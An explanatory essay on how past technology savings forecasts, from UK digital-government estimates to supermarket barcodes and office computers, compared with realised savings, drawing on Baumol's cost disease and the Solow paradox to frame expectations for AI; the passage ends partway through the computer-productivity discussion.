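# How Well Past Forecasts of Savings from Technology Held Up, and What That Implies for AI

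## How a savings forecast is made and how it can be checked

A savings forecast estimates how much less an organisation, industry or country would spend on an activity if it adopted a new technology. Economists, consultants, governments and vendors have made such forecasts for barcodes, office computers, electronic medical records and government IT, and now make them for artificial intelligence. For example, the UK government's *State of digital government review*, from January 2025, put the yearly gain from fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion, or 4–7% of public spending.

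Many earlier savings forecasts were too high, and a few were too low. Judging them takes care because "savings" can mean staff time freed, a smaller budget, or money that has only moved elsewhere.

### From a list of tasks to a national figure

Most forecasters use roughly the same method. They identify the tasks the technology would affect, estimate the saving on each, and scale it up to everyone who does that kind of work. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide for officials who have to justify spending on technology, sets out the steps for AI. Officials list the job roles, identify the tasks within them that AI would change, estimate the hours staff now spend on those tasks, and price the hours saved at average salaries.

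The Government Digital Service, the central unit for such projects, has applied a version of this to the civil service. It used a language model to break 200,000 job descriptions into more than 1.5 million tasks and score how far current AI tools could help with each task or take it over. It estimated potential savings of £6.3 billion a year. Consultancies use similar methods. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* describes a forecast for the British economy that multiplies three numbers for each sector: how much more productive AI makes a worker, the share of tasks it affects, and how much adoption by firms rises. The product is a gain in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital.

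The inputs vary a good deal in quality. Deciding which tasks a machine could do is largely a matter of judgement. British officials judged 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior civil service grade, to be routine and so open to automation, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. The saving per task usually comes from a pilot or, if nobody has run one, from expert opinion. In one British pilot, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, around 6% of a working day, according to the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. Microsoft notes on its page about the trial that the participants estimated those minutes themselves.

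Forecasters then scale up their estimate. For the £45 billion, officials extended an internal analysis of central government, the health service and the police to the whole public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Simpler and more automated work accounts for £36 billion of the total, cheaper online channels for £4 billion, and less fraud and error for £6 billion. The £36 billion is the bottom of a range that runs to £72 billion. Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" and also "a guess".

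Both descriptions seem fair. Nothing is wrong with multiplying the inputs, but their errors multiply too. If three inputs are each 25% too high, the forecast will be nearly twice what it should be (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95).

### What the number refers to

The £45 billion is a **technical potential**, not a prediction. It is the amount that could be saved if people widely adopted a technology and used it well. Hagen and Richmond (2008) distinguished potential from likely effects in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, which reviewed forecasts for medical records for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress. A likely effect accounts for obstacles, such as insurers' payment rules that leave a doctor worse off for ordering fewer tests.

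A technical potential is hard to refute and hard to budget with, since it can be correct even if no money is ever saved. When an MP asked why the £45 billion did not appear in the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, a Treasury minister called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The government has given no date for it. The Spending Review did commit departments to almost £14 billion of efficiency gains by 2028–29, from property and procurement as well as technology. An auditor can test that figure because it has a deadline and counting rules.

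**Gross savings** are savings before subtracting the cost of buying, installing and running the technology; **net savings** are what remains afterwards. In a worked example from UK government guidance, a service handles 100,000 transactions a year, which cost 25p each online, £4 by phone and £8 by post. Moving 10,000 phone users and 10,000 postal users online saves £3.75 per phone user and £7.75 per postal user, or £115,000 in total. This is a gross figure because the unit costs leave out the cost of making the change, which a full business case must include separately. When the government published the £45 billion benefit, it did not yet know what achieving it would cost. Licences alone can be expensive. Verdict, a trade publication, put the list price of Copilot at £277.20 per user a year, or around £140 million for the whole civil service.

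Savings are also measured against a **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened without the technology or policy. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising spending proposals, calls this "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing, because people go on adapting and buying equipment anyway. The choice of counterfactual can change an estimate a great deal. In CBO's *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), the agency's director objected that a forecast by RAND, a US research institute, had measured savings against adoption of medical computing at its 2004 level. Doctors would have kept buying computers under existing law, so only the additional purchases could be credited to a new law.

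A savings forecast can be checked by calculating its **realization ratio**, which is measured savings divided by forecast savings, with both defined in the same way. A ratio of 0.3 means that 30% of the forecast savings were achieved. The UK Treasury uses a similar idea to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to overstate benefits and understate costs. Under the government's appraisal rules, officials should record the average gap between what past proposals promised and what they delivered, then use it to lower the estimated benefits and raise the estimated costs of the next proposal.

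### Real savings and transfers

A real saving frees labour, materials or machine time for some other use. *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs* (Girosi, Meili and Scoville, 2005) counted efficiency savings in this sense, as the gain from doing the same task with fewer resources. A bill can also fall because of a transfer, in which one party pays less, another receives less, and society has no more resources than before.

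Many savings are partly a saving of resources and partly a transfer of money. Suppose a doctor sees on a patient's electronic record that a laboratory ran a blood test last week, and so doesn't order another. The insurer saves the whole fee, but the resources saved are smaller, perhaps a few minutes of a technician's time and some chemicals, because the laboratory still has to pay for its building and analyser. The rest of the fee is, at least for a while, a transfer from the laboratory to the insurer. The £6 billion that the British government hopes to recover from fraud and error seems similar. Stopping a false claim is well worth doing, but it mostly returns money to the taxpayer and frees little labour.

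Some savings also shift costs elsewhere. Hagen and Richmond point out that hospitals often shorten the average stay by sending patients to nursing facilities, so someone else pays part of what the hospital saves. To account for this, the UK government's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) bars departments from counting a saving that causes unplanned costs in another department or in local government. Raising fees does not count as a saving either.

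Even a real saving may go to someone other than the buyer. A doctor who paid for the record system gains nothing when a laboratory runs fewer tests, and loses income if those tests would have been run in the doctor's own office. Hagen and Richmond call savings that go to others "external", and thought they were a likely reason that independent practices had computerised more slowly than health systems that employ the doctors and also run the insurance plan.

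### From the forecast to a smaller budget

Suppose the saving is real. Several things still have to happen before anyone's budget shrinks.

For a savings forecast to hold, people have to use the technology. The UK government advises officials to test their calculations at both 70% and 90% adoption, and its own estimate for putting all government services online assumes that at most 90% of use will ever move there. The effect per user also has to match the pilot's, and whether it does depends on who took part in the pilot. The same guidance cites a study in which customer-support agents with an AI tool handled 14% more inquiries an hour on average, but the least skilled gained 34% and the most skilled very little. A pilot made up mostly of novices would therefore overstate the gain for an employer whose staff are mostly experienced.

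Next, somebody has to turn the freed time into lower spending, and this step is easy to overlook. The UK government separates cash-releasing savings, which reduce spending, from non-cash-releasing ones, which do not. Its example is a team of ten that answers 100 queries an hour and, with a new IT system, answers 150 on the same budget. To release cash while still answering 100 queries, the manager would have to cut the team to seven. Small organisations may not have that option. Hagen and Richmond note that in a small medical practice the person who fetches the paper charts usually also books appointments and sends out the bills, so ending the chart-fetching does not remove a post. Of the £6.3 billion estimated for the civil service, only £1.1 billion, about 17%, is cost reduction, and the other £5.2 billion is productivity.

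Forecasters then subtract running costs and the cost of extra use from the remaining savings. People tend to use more of a service when it becomes cheaper or easier to get, an effect economists call induced demand. Hagen and Richmond expected induced demand to reduce the savings from medical computing but not eliminate them.

In this invented example, a forecaster predicts that a new system will save an industry $100 million a year.

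| Step | Assumption | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Everyone adopts and gets the full effect | $100m |
| Adoption | 70% of the industry uses the system | $70m |
| Effect per user | Users get 60% of the promised effect | $42m |
| Freed time turned into budget cuts | Managers cut spending by half the value of the time saved | $21m |
| Running cost | Licences, support and maintenance cost $12m | $9m |
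| Extra use | Customers use $10m more of the service | −$1m |

None of these assumptions describes a failed system. Many people would consider a system moderately successful if 70% of an industry used it and it did 60% of what its makers promised. But the first three steps together reduce the forecast saving to 21% of its original size, and the costs do not shrink in proportion. The $12 million running cost was 12% of the original forecast but is more than half of the remaining $21 million. The result is also sensitive to the adoption rate. With 90% adoption and the same costs, the industry would end up $5 million ahead, although wider adoption would probably raise the running cost and the extra use as well. The table leaves out one-off implementation costs, such as training staff and redesigning their work, which would lower the result in the early years.

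The realization ratio for this forecast depends on what the forecaster promised. If the $100 million was the value of staff time saved, the matching measurement is $42 million and the ratio is 0.42. If it was a reduction in the industry's budget, the matching measurement is a loss of $1 million and the ratio is slightly below zero. A forecast cannot really be scored unless the forecaster specifies which type of saving it covers, and comparing a forecast of time saved with a change in budgets gives a ratio that means very little.

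### Rising budgets and invisible gains

In a large sector, whether total spending fell is a weak test of a savings forecast. Hagen and Richmond compare the two best-known forecasts for American medical computing, each of about $80 billion a year, with total health spending of about $2 trillion, which makes each forecast saving about 4% of the total. If spending were growing by 5% a year for other reasons, the entire saving could arrive at once and the country would still spend slightly more than the year before. Those reasons might include more patients, new treatments, or wages that must keep pace with those in industries where productivity grows faster (Baumol's cost disease). A savings forecast is a claim about the difference between actual spending and what spending would have been without the technology, so checking it requires an estimate of both.

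If spending rises despite a forecast of savings, the forecaster can always claim that it would have risen even more without the technology. That claim needs evidence, such as a comparison with similar organisations that adopted the technology later or not at all. Without such evidence, the forecast is unconfirmed. Falling spending also proves little by itself, because a department can spend less by cancelling a programme and delivering less, which the UK government does not class as an efficiency.

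Some gains never appear in a budget. If the team answers 150 queries instead of 100 at the same cost, the public gets 50% more answers but the budget doesn't change. In the invented example, the industry's budget ended $1 million worse off, but staff had $21 million worth of time for other work and customers had $10 million worth of additional service. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what staff did with the time and how much customers valued the service, and the accounts don't show either of these.

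Forecasters can try to put a price on better service. For a faster passport office, the UK government suggests multiplying the value of having a passport for one day by the number of days cut from the wait. The daily value is much harder to establish than the number of days, and a generous guess can produce almost any benefit. The government's guidance also describes an AI system that seems to have made service both cheaper and better. At Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity network, it cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and reduced waits from 24 hours to less than a minute. But the advisers moved from the contact centre to front-line work, and the charity presumably still pays them. Its total spending may therefore have fallen by much less than £470,000, while its clients got quicker answers and more advisers to talk to.

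## Why services grow dearer as machines improve: Baumol's argument since the 1960s

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automation would put people out of work. Computer-directed machines had begun to run assembly lines and do secretarial work, and McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public. Congress responded in August 1964 by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its task, according to The New York Review of Books, was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Only two of the 14 members were economists. The members included Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

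In *Technology and the American Economy* (February 1966), the commission rejected the idea that a "glut of productivity" would soon make paid work obsolete. Output per hour outside farming had grown by 2% a year before the end of the Second World War and by 2.5% a year since, which was faster but not revolutionary. New inventions still took up to 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to matter much to the economy. The commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand, and wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its case was already getting stronger, as unemployment had fallen from 5.0% when the commission was created to 3.8% when it reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014).

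The commission also published projections for 1975, which assumed 3% unemployment. Total employment would grow from 70.4 million to 88.7 million, and services would provide 64% of jobs, up from 59%. Manufacturing employment would grow by 14%, and state and local government employment by 69%.

The move into services did continue. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, put services at about 60% of the American economy in 1950 and 80% in 2018. The commission's suggestion that technical progress might speed up further held up less well. Triplett and Bosworth (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, report that output per hour outside farming grew by only 1.3% a year between 1973 and 1995.

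While the commission was studying jobs, the economist William Baumol was working out what uneven progress would do to costs.

### From the concert hall to a model of the economy

Baumol developed the idea with William Bowen in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), a study of theatre, opera, music and dance. Performers cannot raise their output per hour the way a factory can. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and Baumol remarked that critics and audience would view any attempt to improve on this "with concern".

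Helland and Tabarrok give a similar example using Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes four players 40 minutes, or about 2.7 hours of labour, just as it did in 1826. At an average production worker's real wage, that labour cost about $3 in 1826 and $70 in 2010. It cost about 23 times as much because workers in other industries had become far more productive, and employers everywhere had to pay more to attract anyone.

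Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended this to the whole economy. He divided it into a progressive sector, where output per hour rises steadily, and a stagnant sector, where it hardly rises. Labour plays a different part in each. A manufacturer can keep reducing the hours that go into an air conditioner because the buyer doesn't care how many it took, whereas parents care how much of a teacher's time their child gets.

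The model assumes that labour is the only cost and that both sectors pay the same wage. Let *G* be the factor by which productivity in the progressive sector has grown after *t* years. If it grows at rate *r*, then *G* = *e*^(*rt*). The wage rises at the same rate. With *a*, *b* and *w* as constants:

- Stagnant output = *a* × stagnant workers
- Progressive output = *b* × progressive workers × *G*
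- Wage in both sectors = *w* × *G*

Unit cost is the wage bill divided by output. In the progressive sector *G* cancels out, so unit cost stays at *w*/*b*. In the stagnant sector nothing offsets the rising wage, so unit cost is *wG*/*a* and rises at rate *r* without limit. The assumption about wages affects only the general price level. If wages stood still, services would keep their old price and goods would become cheaper at rate *r*, so the ratio of their prices would be the same.

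The effect on employment depends on how buyers respond. If they keep spending the same share of their income on each sector, no workers move between sectors, so service output stays the same while goods output grows. Baumol thought this had already happened to hand-worked furniture and large houses full of servants.

He expected people to keep buying education and similar services despite the price. Suppose, then, that the outputs of the two sectors stay in proportion. The ratio of stagnant to progressive workers must then rise in line with *G*, so it equals *KG*, where *K* is the ratio at the start. It follows that:

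- Stagnant sector's share of workers = *KG* / (1 + *KG*)
- Growth rate of total output = *r* / (1 + *KG*)

Because the two sectors' outputs stay in proportion, total output grows at the same rate as stagnant output, which grows only as fast as the stagnant sector's workforce. Differentiating the logarithm of that sector's share of workers gives a growth rate of *r*/(1 + *KG*), which is *r* multiplied by the share of workers still in the progressive sector. As *G* increases, nearly everyone ends up in the stagnant sector and growth approaches zero.

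In the invented economy below, half the workers start in each sector and *r* is 2% a year.

| Year | Price of a good | Price of a service | Workers in services | Output of each sector (start = 100) | Growth of total output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 50% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10 | $100 | $122 | 55% | 110 | 0.9% |
| 20 | $100 | $149 | 60% | 120 | 0.8% |
| 30 | $100 | $182 | 65% | 129 | 0.7% |

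### Who can afford the dearer services

After 30 years the service costs 82% more, but wages have also risen by 82%, so an hour's pay buys the same amount of the service and 82% more goods. People consume 29% more of both. Growth in Baumol's equations slows but never turns negative, so a society with rising productivity can always afford the more expensive services. Helland and Tabarrok describe such services as "costlier but not less affordable", and prefer the term "Baumol effect" because they don't think the effect is a disease.

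Baumol's own paper was much gloomier, because its subject was the finances of American cities. Cities mostly provide education, policing, hospitals and social services, which he placed in the stagnant sector. If a government paid for all the services in the table, it would have to raise taxes from 50% to 65% of national income just to keep services growing as fast as goods. The country would have the money, but a city that raised its taxes alone would drive away businesses and residents. Baumol noted that reforming mayors, who blamed rising budgets on waste and corruption, were regularly puzzled when removing these did not free the funds they needed.

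The argument also assumes that everyone's wages rise together. Helland and Tabarrok found that the real incomes of doctors in the United States tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of bus drivers and barbers barely changed. If medical fees followed doctors' incomes, a bus driver would have to work about three times as long to pay for the same consultation. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review of the model, considers how to help poorer people who can't afford some services as inequality grows.

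### Limits on savings, and savings that budgets hide

Automating a task can save no more than that task's share of total cost. If a task makes up a share *s* of an organisation's costs and a machine divides the cost of that task by *n*, total cost falls by a fraction *s* × (1 − 1/*n*). Suppose a hypothetical clinic spends 20% of its budget on paperwork and the rest on staff time with patients. Software that halves the cost of paperwork saves 10% of the budget. Software that cuts it to a tenth saves 18%, and eliminating the cost entirely would save 20%.

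Automating a task can save no more than that task's share of total costs, which forecasters can easily forget when a machine performs it spectacularly well. British officials thought 62% of administrative assistants' work was routine. Automating all of it would save at most 62% of that grade's pay, which is only part of the civil service's pay bill. Repeated improvements to the same task also save less each time. The clinic's second halving of paperwork costs would save 5% of the original budget, and its third 2.5%. Some economists use the same arithmetic in growth models of AI, where tasks that improve slowly limit overall growth.

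A technology can exceed the limit only by changing other tasks, for example, when an electronic record prevents a duplicate blood test. A forecaster who counts on such savings needs to explain which other tasks will shrink, and why.

Baumol's model also gives a reason why budgets keep rising despite real savings. Suppose the clinic spends $100 million a year and its costs rise by 2% a year because wages do. After ten years it would spend $122 million without the software, or $110 million if the software has halved the cost of paperwork. The accounts would then show a $10 million rise in annual spending, even though the software was saving $12 million a year. A one-time saving of 10% offsets about five years of such growth, after which the budget rises past its original level. This is why Baumol called efforts to offset the rising costs "merely palliatives" in the long run.

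Counting labour as well as money helps to separate savings from the effect of rising wages. Helland and Tabarrok did this for American public schools. Real spending per pupil doubled from $6,920 in 1980 to $13,992 in 2007, but staff per 100 pupils rose only from 10 to 12.5, so most of the extra money went on paying more for each member of staff. If the clinic's software works, staff hours per patient should fall even while the clinic's budget rises. Counting hours can also mislead if the staff are now more skilled or the patients are sicker.

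### What the price data show

Nordhaus tested the model on American industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006; journal version 2008). Relative prices clearly rose in industries with slow technical progress, as Baumol predicted. These industries' share of the economy also grew, which slowed overall productivity growth. But their output fell relative to that of other industries, so the actual drag on growth was milder than in the table. Helland and Tabarrok cite an estimate by the economist Dietz Vollrath that the shift towards slower industries reduced productivity growth from 0.5% to 0.4% a year between 2000 and 2015.

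Helland and Tabarrok's data also support Baumol's argument. Between 1950 and 2016, the real price of education rose more than fivefold and that of health care more than threefold, while that of home appliances fell to about a seventh of its 1950 level. The price of car repair rose 75% while the price of new cars halved. They also compared 139 industries from 1987 to 2016 and found that prices rose most where total factor productivity grew least, especially in industries that also employed many graduates. They found little sign that regulation had raised prices. Prices did rise slightly more in industries where the four largest firms had gained market share, but this result depended entirely on tobacco and petroleum.

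Comparing prices with productivity can exaggerate the link between them, because statisticians usually estimate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the rise in price and understates productivity. Some of the correlation would then appear even if Baumol were wrong. Helland and Tabarrok accept that services are hard to measure, but argue that the gap is too large to be an error. Between 1950 and 2010, productivity in manufacturing grew sixfold relative to productivity in health, education and government services. Their argument seems right for the general pattern, but the estimate for any one industry could still be well off.

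### The dispute over health costs

Health care fits Baumol's model less well than string quartets do, because the model assumes that everyone's pay rises at the same rate. Average real incomes in the United States rose by about 50% between 1960 and 2016, while those of doctors and nurses tripled. The number of doctors per head also more than doubled. Together, these changes made the country's doctors about six times as expensive, and a general rise in pay explains only part of that increase.

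Helland and Tabarrok attribute much of the rest to the rising price of skilled labour. Dentists, pharmacists and lawyers also roughly doubled their real incomes, and hospitals must compete for people who could have entered other professions. Their critics point to government policy. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, suggested that governments raise prices by subsidising demand and restricting supply, though he asked whether policy could be the cause everywhere when health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries. Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepted the Baumol effect but argued that public spending had greatly amplified it. He reasoned that without that spending, hospitals and schools would have hired fewer people and paid them less.

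Another article on Econlib offers plastic surgery as a counterexample. It needs highly skilled labour, but patients usually pay for it themselves, and its price rose by 32% while consumer prices in general rose by 47%. One specialty can't settle the question, since its techniques may have improved faster than those in other kinds of surgery, but the example suggests that skilled labour alone does not make a service's price rise faster than inflation.

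Other economists emphasise the prices that American doctors and hospitals can charge. "It's the Prices, Stupid", a 2003 article by Gerard Anderson and colleagues, is the best-known example. Helland and Tabarrok point out that it mainly explains why the United States spends more than other countries, rather than why prices keep rising. They make the same point about administrative waste. Suppose administration took 10% of American health spending in 1950, when spending was about $1,000 a head. Even if all other costs had doubled since then, administration would have to take 82% of today's $10,000 a head to account for the growth.

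Market power could raise prices steadily if it kept increasing. Helland and Tabarrok's test doesn't rule this out for hospitals, because it measures the share of the four largest firms in a whole industry. A hospital with no rival nearby can charge high prices even if its share of the national market is small.

Robert Hall and Charles Jones offer another explanation, that richer people choose to spend a larger share of their income on living longer. Helland and Tabarrok reply that this explains why people buy more care but not why each unit of care costs more. They also cite a study of American oil booms, during which health spending rose by a smaller percentage than local incomes.

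The Baumol effect probably explains a good part of the rise in health costs, and policy and market power add to the rise in the United States. The mix of causes matters for savings forecasts because a machine that saves labour should eventually lower prices where hospitals compete, but hospitals that face little competition can keep the saving as higher pay or profit. Insurers may then see no reduction.

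### Services that stopped being stagnant

Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution announced in 2002 that "Baumol's Disease has been cured". They explained in *Services Productivity in the United States* that they meant labour productivity in services was now growing as fast as in the rest of the economy. In their data for 22 service industries, weighted by output, it grew by 1.0% a year between 1977 and 1995 and by 3.0% a year between 1995 and 2000. Growth sped up in 15 of the 22 industries. Total factor productivity growth in services rose from almost nothing to 1.4% a year.

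Information technology played a large part in this growth. Triplett and Bosworth's *Productivity in the US Services Sector* credits service industries with 80% of the technology's contribution to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. The technology explained less of the acceleration, because computers had already been raising productivity in services before 1995. The follow-up study, *The Early 21st Century U.S. Productivity Expansion is Still in Services*, found that services became an even more important source of productivity growth after 2000.

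These findings refute the claim that services as a group must stagnate, but not Baumol's mechanism, which requires only that some activities improve more slowly than others. Seven of the 22 industries did not speed up, and excluding brokerage lowers the simple average acceleration from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8. Helland and Tabarrok's price data, which run to 2016, still show the old pattern in education and health.

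Baumol's mechanism has therefore held up better than his judgement of which activities would stay stagnant. He allowed that a "complete revolution" in teaching methods might overcome the limits on class size, but saw little prospect of one. Virginia Tech later moved introductory mathematics for 8,000 students a year into a hall of computers with a few roving instructors, and pass rates rose. In 1967 Baumol also placed retailing in the stagnant sector, because he thought the growth in output per worker from self-service and supermarkets could not continue.

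## Barcodes and business computers, 1970s to 2005

American grocers' agreed barcode, the Universal Product Code, was first used in a retail sale on 26 June 1974, at a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio. Baumol had judged retailing stagnant seven years earlier. The grocery industry had already forecast how much barcodes would save. Savings fell well short of that forecast for the first ten years, but by the late 1990s consultants put them at several times the forecast.

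### What grocers expected to save

Grocers in the early 1970s earned less than a penny of profit on each dollar of sales, and each chain used its own product numbers. In August 1970 a committee of executives from manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers met to agree on a single code, and hired the consultancy McKinsey to help. *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena, 2014), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that McKinsey concentrated on "hard" savings in cashiers' time and the cost of putting price stickers on goods. The industry expected these savings to reach $1.4 billion, most of it for retailers. McKinsey also identified "soft" savings, such as better control of inventory, but played them down because the committee knew that retailers cared more about quick profits.

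*The Case for the Readable Code* (Fleisher, 1974) gives McKinsey's estimate for one store with sales of $60,000 a week. McKinsey assumed that manufacturers would print codes on 75% of items and that the store would show prices only on the shelf.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Cashiers' labour | $34,000 |
| Marking and re-marking prices | $12,000 |
| Records and store reports | $12,000 |
| Fewer errors at the till | $6,000 |
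| **Gross saving** | **$64,000** |
| Marking uncoded goods in the store | −$6,000 |
| Equipment | −$23,000 |
| **Net saving** | **$35,000 (1.12% of sales)** |

A grocer with a margin below 1% would have more than doubled its profit. Fleisher, who advised retailers at the accounting firm Touche Ross, also listed benefits without estimating their monetary value, including fewer empty shelves and better evidence on which advertisements worked. He thought the "real benefits" would come from using the information.

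Such lists rarely include prices, for good reason. *What is RFID worth to your company* (Laubacher, Kothari and colleagues, 2005) points out that the costs of an activity come mainly from its own parts, whereas its benefits usually come from its effects on other activities. A manager can time a cashier, but the value of knowing that soup is running low depends on what the store's buyer, the warehouse and the soup company do about it.

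Fleisher also saw that the estimated savings depended on what the new equipment was compared with. The Jewel chain was already saving 0.25% of sales with electronic tills that had no scanners. Another supermarket installed electronic tills and then realised that better staff scheduling alone would have let it manage with two fewer checkouts per store. Fleisher advised grocers to compare new equipment with a well-run manual store rather than with their existing stores.

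### The first ten years

McKinsey calculated that barcodes would pay for themselves once manufacturers had coded three-quarters of their goods and 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners. Manufacturers moved quickly, partly because new federal rules on nutrition labels forced many of them to redesign their packaging anyway, but stores were slow to install scanners. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2017) reports that about half of supermarket goods by volume carried a barcode by mid-1975, but only thirty stores were scanning them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered for codes, but there were only 78 scanner installations. By the end of 1984, more than 10,000 supermarkets had scanners, which was under a third of all supermarkets and about 8% of all grocery stores.

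The usual explanation is that each side waited for the other. In *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, the economist Emek Basker (2012) tested another explanation, that early scanners weren't worth buying. Basker matched records of scanner installations to census data on individual stores for 1972, 1977 and 1982. All the stores in the main comparison had installed scanners by the end of 1984, so Basker could use the late adopters to estimate how the early ones would have done without scanners. This avoids comparing adopters with stores that never adopted, which tended to be smaller and less productive.

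Scanners raised sales per dollar of payroll by about 4.5%. The gain was only about 2.2% in the first year, perhaps because managers were distracted and cashiers were still learning. Neither sales nor the number of employees changed, so the saving must have come from shorter hours or lower hourly pay. The average store saved $36,500 a year in 1982 dollars. Basker's estimate would be too high if stores made other improvements when they installed scanners, but stores showed no unusual gains just before installing them.

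McKinsey's three forecast payroll savings, minus the cost of marking uncoded goods, total $52,000. That is about $100,000 in the 1982 dollars Basker uses, because consumer prices roughly doubled between 1974 and 1982. Actual payroll savings were therefore a little over a third of the forecast, and probably less, since the stores that bought early scanners were larger than McKinsey's example. Popular forecasts were less accurate. Creative Computing (1976) repeated a prediction that barcodes would cut labour costs by 20%, but Basker found a fall of about 5%.

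An early scanning system for a large store cost around $300,000 in 1982 dollars, or more than eight years of payroll savings before maintenance and interest. Some stores replaced their scanners within a few years. Basker concluded that stores probably lost money on the early systems, contrary to McKinsey's forecast, and that this slowed adoption more than the difficulty of getting everyone to adopt at the same time. High interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s probably also slowed adoption.

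Part of the shortfall came from politics. Unions feared job losses, and consumer groups feared that shoppers would be overcharged if packages carried no prices. By 1976 six states required supermarkets with scanners to keep putting a price on every item. Elsewhere the industry made a deal with the unions to leave most price stickers in place, and by 1989 only half of stores had removed them. In 1986 the president of a supermarket chain in Michigan, one of the six states, estimated that removing them would save about $25,000 a year per store. McKinsey's $12,000 for price marking comes to about $27,000 in 1986 prices, so that part of the forecast seems to have been sound, but the law prevented stores from collecting the saving.

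### The anniversary estimate

In 1999 Vineet Garg, Charles Jones and Christopher Sheedy of the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimated in *17 Billion Reasons to Say Thanks* that barcodes were saving American grocers $17 billion a year. Supermarket News (2009) gives the figure as $18 billion. Laubacher and colleagues put the benefits in 1997 at over $15 billion, in an industry with sales of $300 billion.

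Neither Supermarket News nor Gerena names anyone who paid for the study. The Uniform Code Council, the industry body that sold the codes, is an obvious candidate. The study came out for the barcode's 25th anniversary, and readers should probably treat it as a favorable estimate rather than an audit.

PwC's total of $17 billion is twelve times the $1.4 billion forecast. Much of that gap comes from inflation and the industry's growth, so shares of sales make a fairer comparison. PwC's total is about 5.7% of sales, five times the 1.12% that McKinsey projected for its example store. That multiple is still not a proper realization ratio, because McKinsey's figure left out the soft savings.

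The hard savings seem to have been close to the forecast. Clodfelter, a professor of retailing, cites trade sources from 1990 and 1993 that put the savings from faster checkouts, fewer price stickers and fewer employees at 1–2% of a retailer's costs. A grocer's costs are nearly as large as its sales, so McKinsey's forecast of 1.12% of sales falls within that range. If the range and PwC's total are both roughly right, about two-thirds or more of the total came from savings that McKinsey had not estimated.

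Inventory was the most important of these, and it took a long time. In 1986, Capps reported in *The Revolutionary and Evolutionary Universal Product Code* that, according to industry consultants, fewer than a tenth of supermarket companies with scanners used the data to make decisions. The others lacked the software, the analysts and often the interest. Later, retailers used scanner data to track stock and to exchange orders and payments with suppliers electronically. Price Chopper, for example, cut the share of packaged groceries out of stock from as much as 4.5% to 2% by letting computers place the orders. But in 2009 an industry analyst said that only a handful of the top 20 food retailers were doing anything sophisticated of this kind. PwC had already complained that grocers, unlike Wal-Mart, were failing to share data with their suppliers and so had missed much of the possible benefit.

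Some uses of the barcode do not appear in the early plans. By 1981 several companies were selling scanner data to advertisers and food manufacturers. Supermarkets later used the data for loyalty cards, and scanning made self-checkout possible. The code spread to more than 25 industries, according to Packaging World's *Happy Birthday, UPC bar code*.

Barcodes may also have widened the choice of goods. The number of products in a typical supermarket more than doubled between 1980 and 2004, and Basker and Simcoe found that manufacturers applied for more trademarks after they registered for a barcode. They caution that firms that expected to grow may have been more likely to register. If barcodes did widen choice, shoppers benefited, but no store would have recorded that benefit as a saving.

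Shoppers probably also received part of the hard savings. Gerena reports that Basker later found that grocery prices fell considerably in the first decade of scanning. The original forecast was that most of the benefit would go to retailers.

Advocates don't usually underestimate savings. McKinsey was openly campaigning for the barcode, but it had to persuade grocers who had thin margins and distrusted large promises, so it based its forecast on savings they could check themselves. Forecasters who are seeking budget approval or selling to enthusiasts have less reason to be so careful.

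### Computers and the productivity statistics

At the same time, offices and factories were buying computers, but few economists could find the benefits. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the **Solow paradox**. Since 1973 output per hour had grown at about half its earlier rate, while computers had become much cheaper and more common.

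Erik Brynjolfsson reviewed the evidence in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993) and grouped the possible explanations under four headings:

- **Mismeasurement.** Computers often improve convenience, variety or speed, which statisticians find hard to count. A bank customer who can withdraw cash at midnight is better off, but the bank's recorded output may be no higher.
- **Lags.** Workers and managers need years to learn how to use computers well.
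- **Redistribution.** A company may use computers to win customers from a rival. It profits, but the industry as a whole produces no more.
- **Mismanagement.** Computers may really be unproductive, and managers may buy them anyway because they follow fashion or judge the benefits badly.

Only the last two mean that the promised savings were missing. Brynjolfsson thought poor measurement was at least as much to blame as poor management, and he soon had better data. In *Paradox Lost?* (1996), he and Lorin Hitt examined 367 large American firms and estimated that an extra dollar of computer capital was associated with 81 cents of extra output each year. That return is before depreciation, which is fast for computers, but it was still far higher than the return on other equipment. Well-run firms may also buy more computers, which would make the return look higher than it was.

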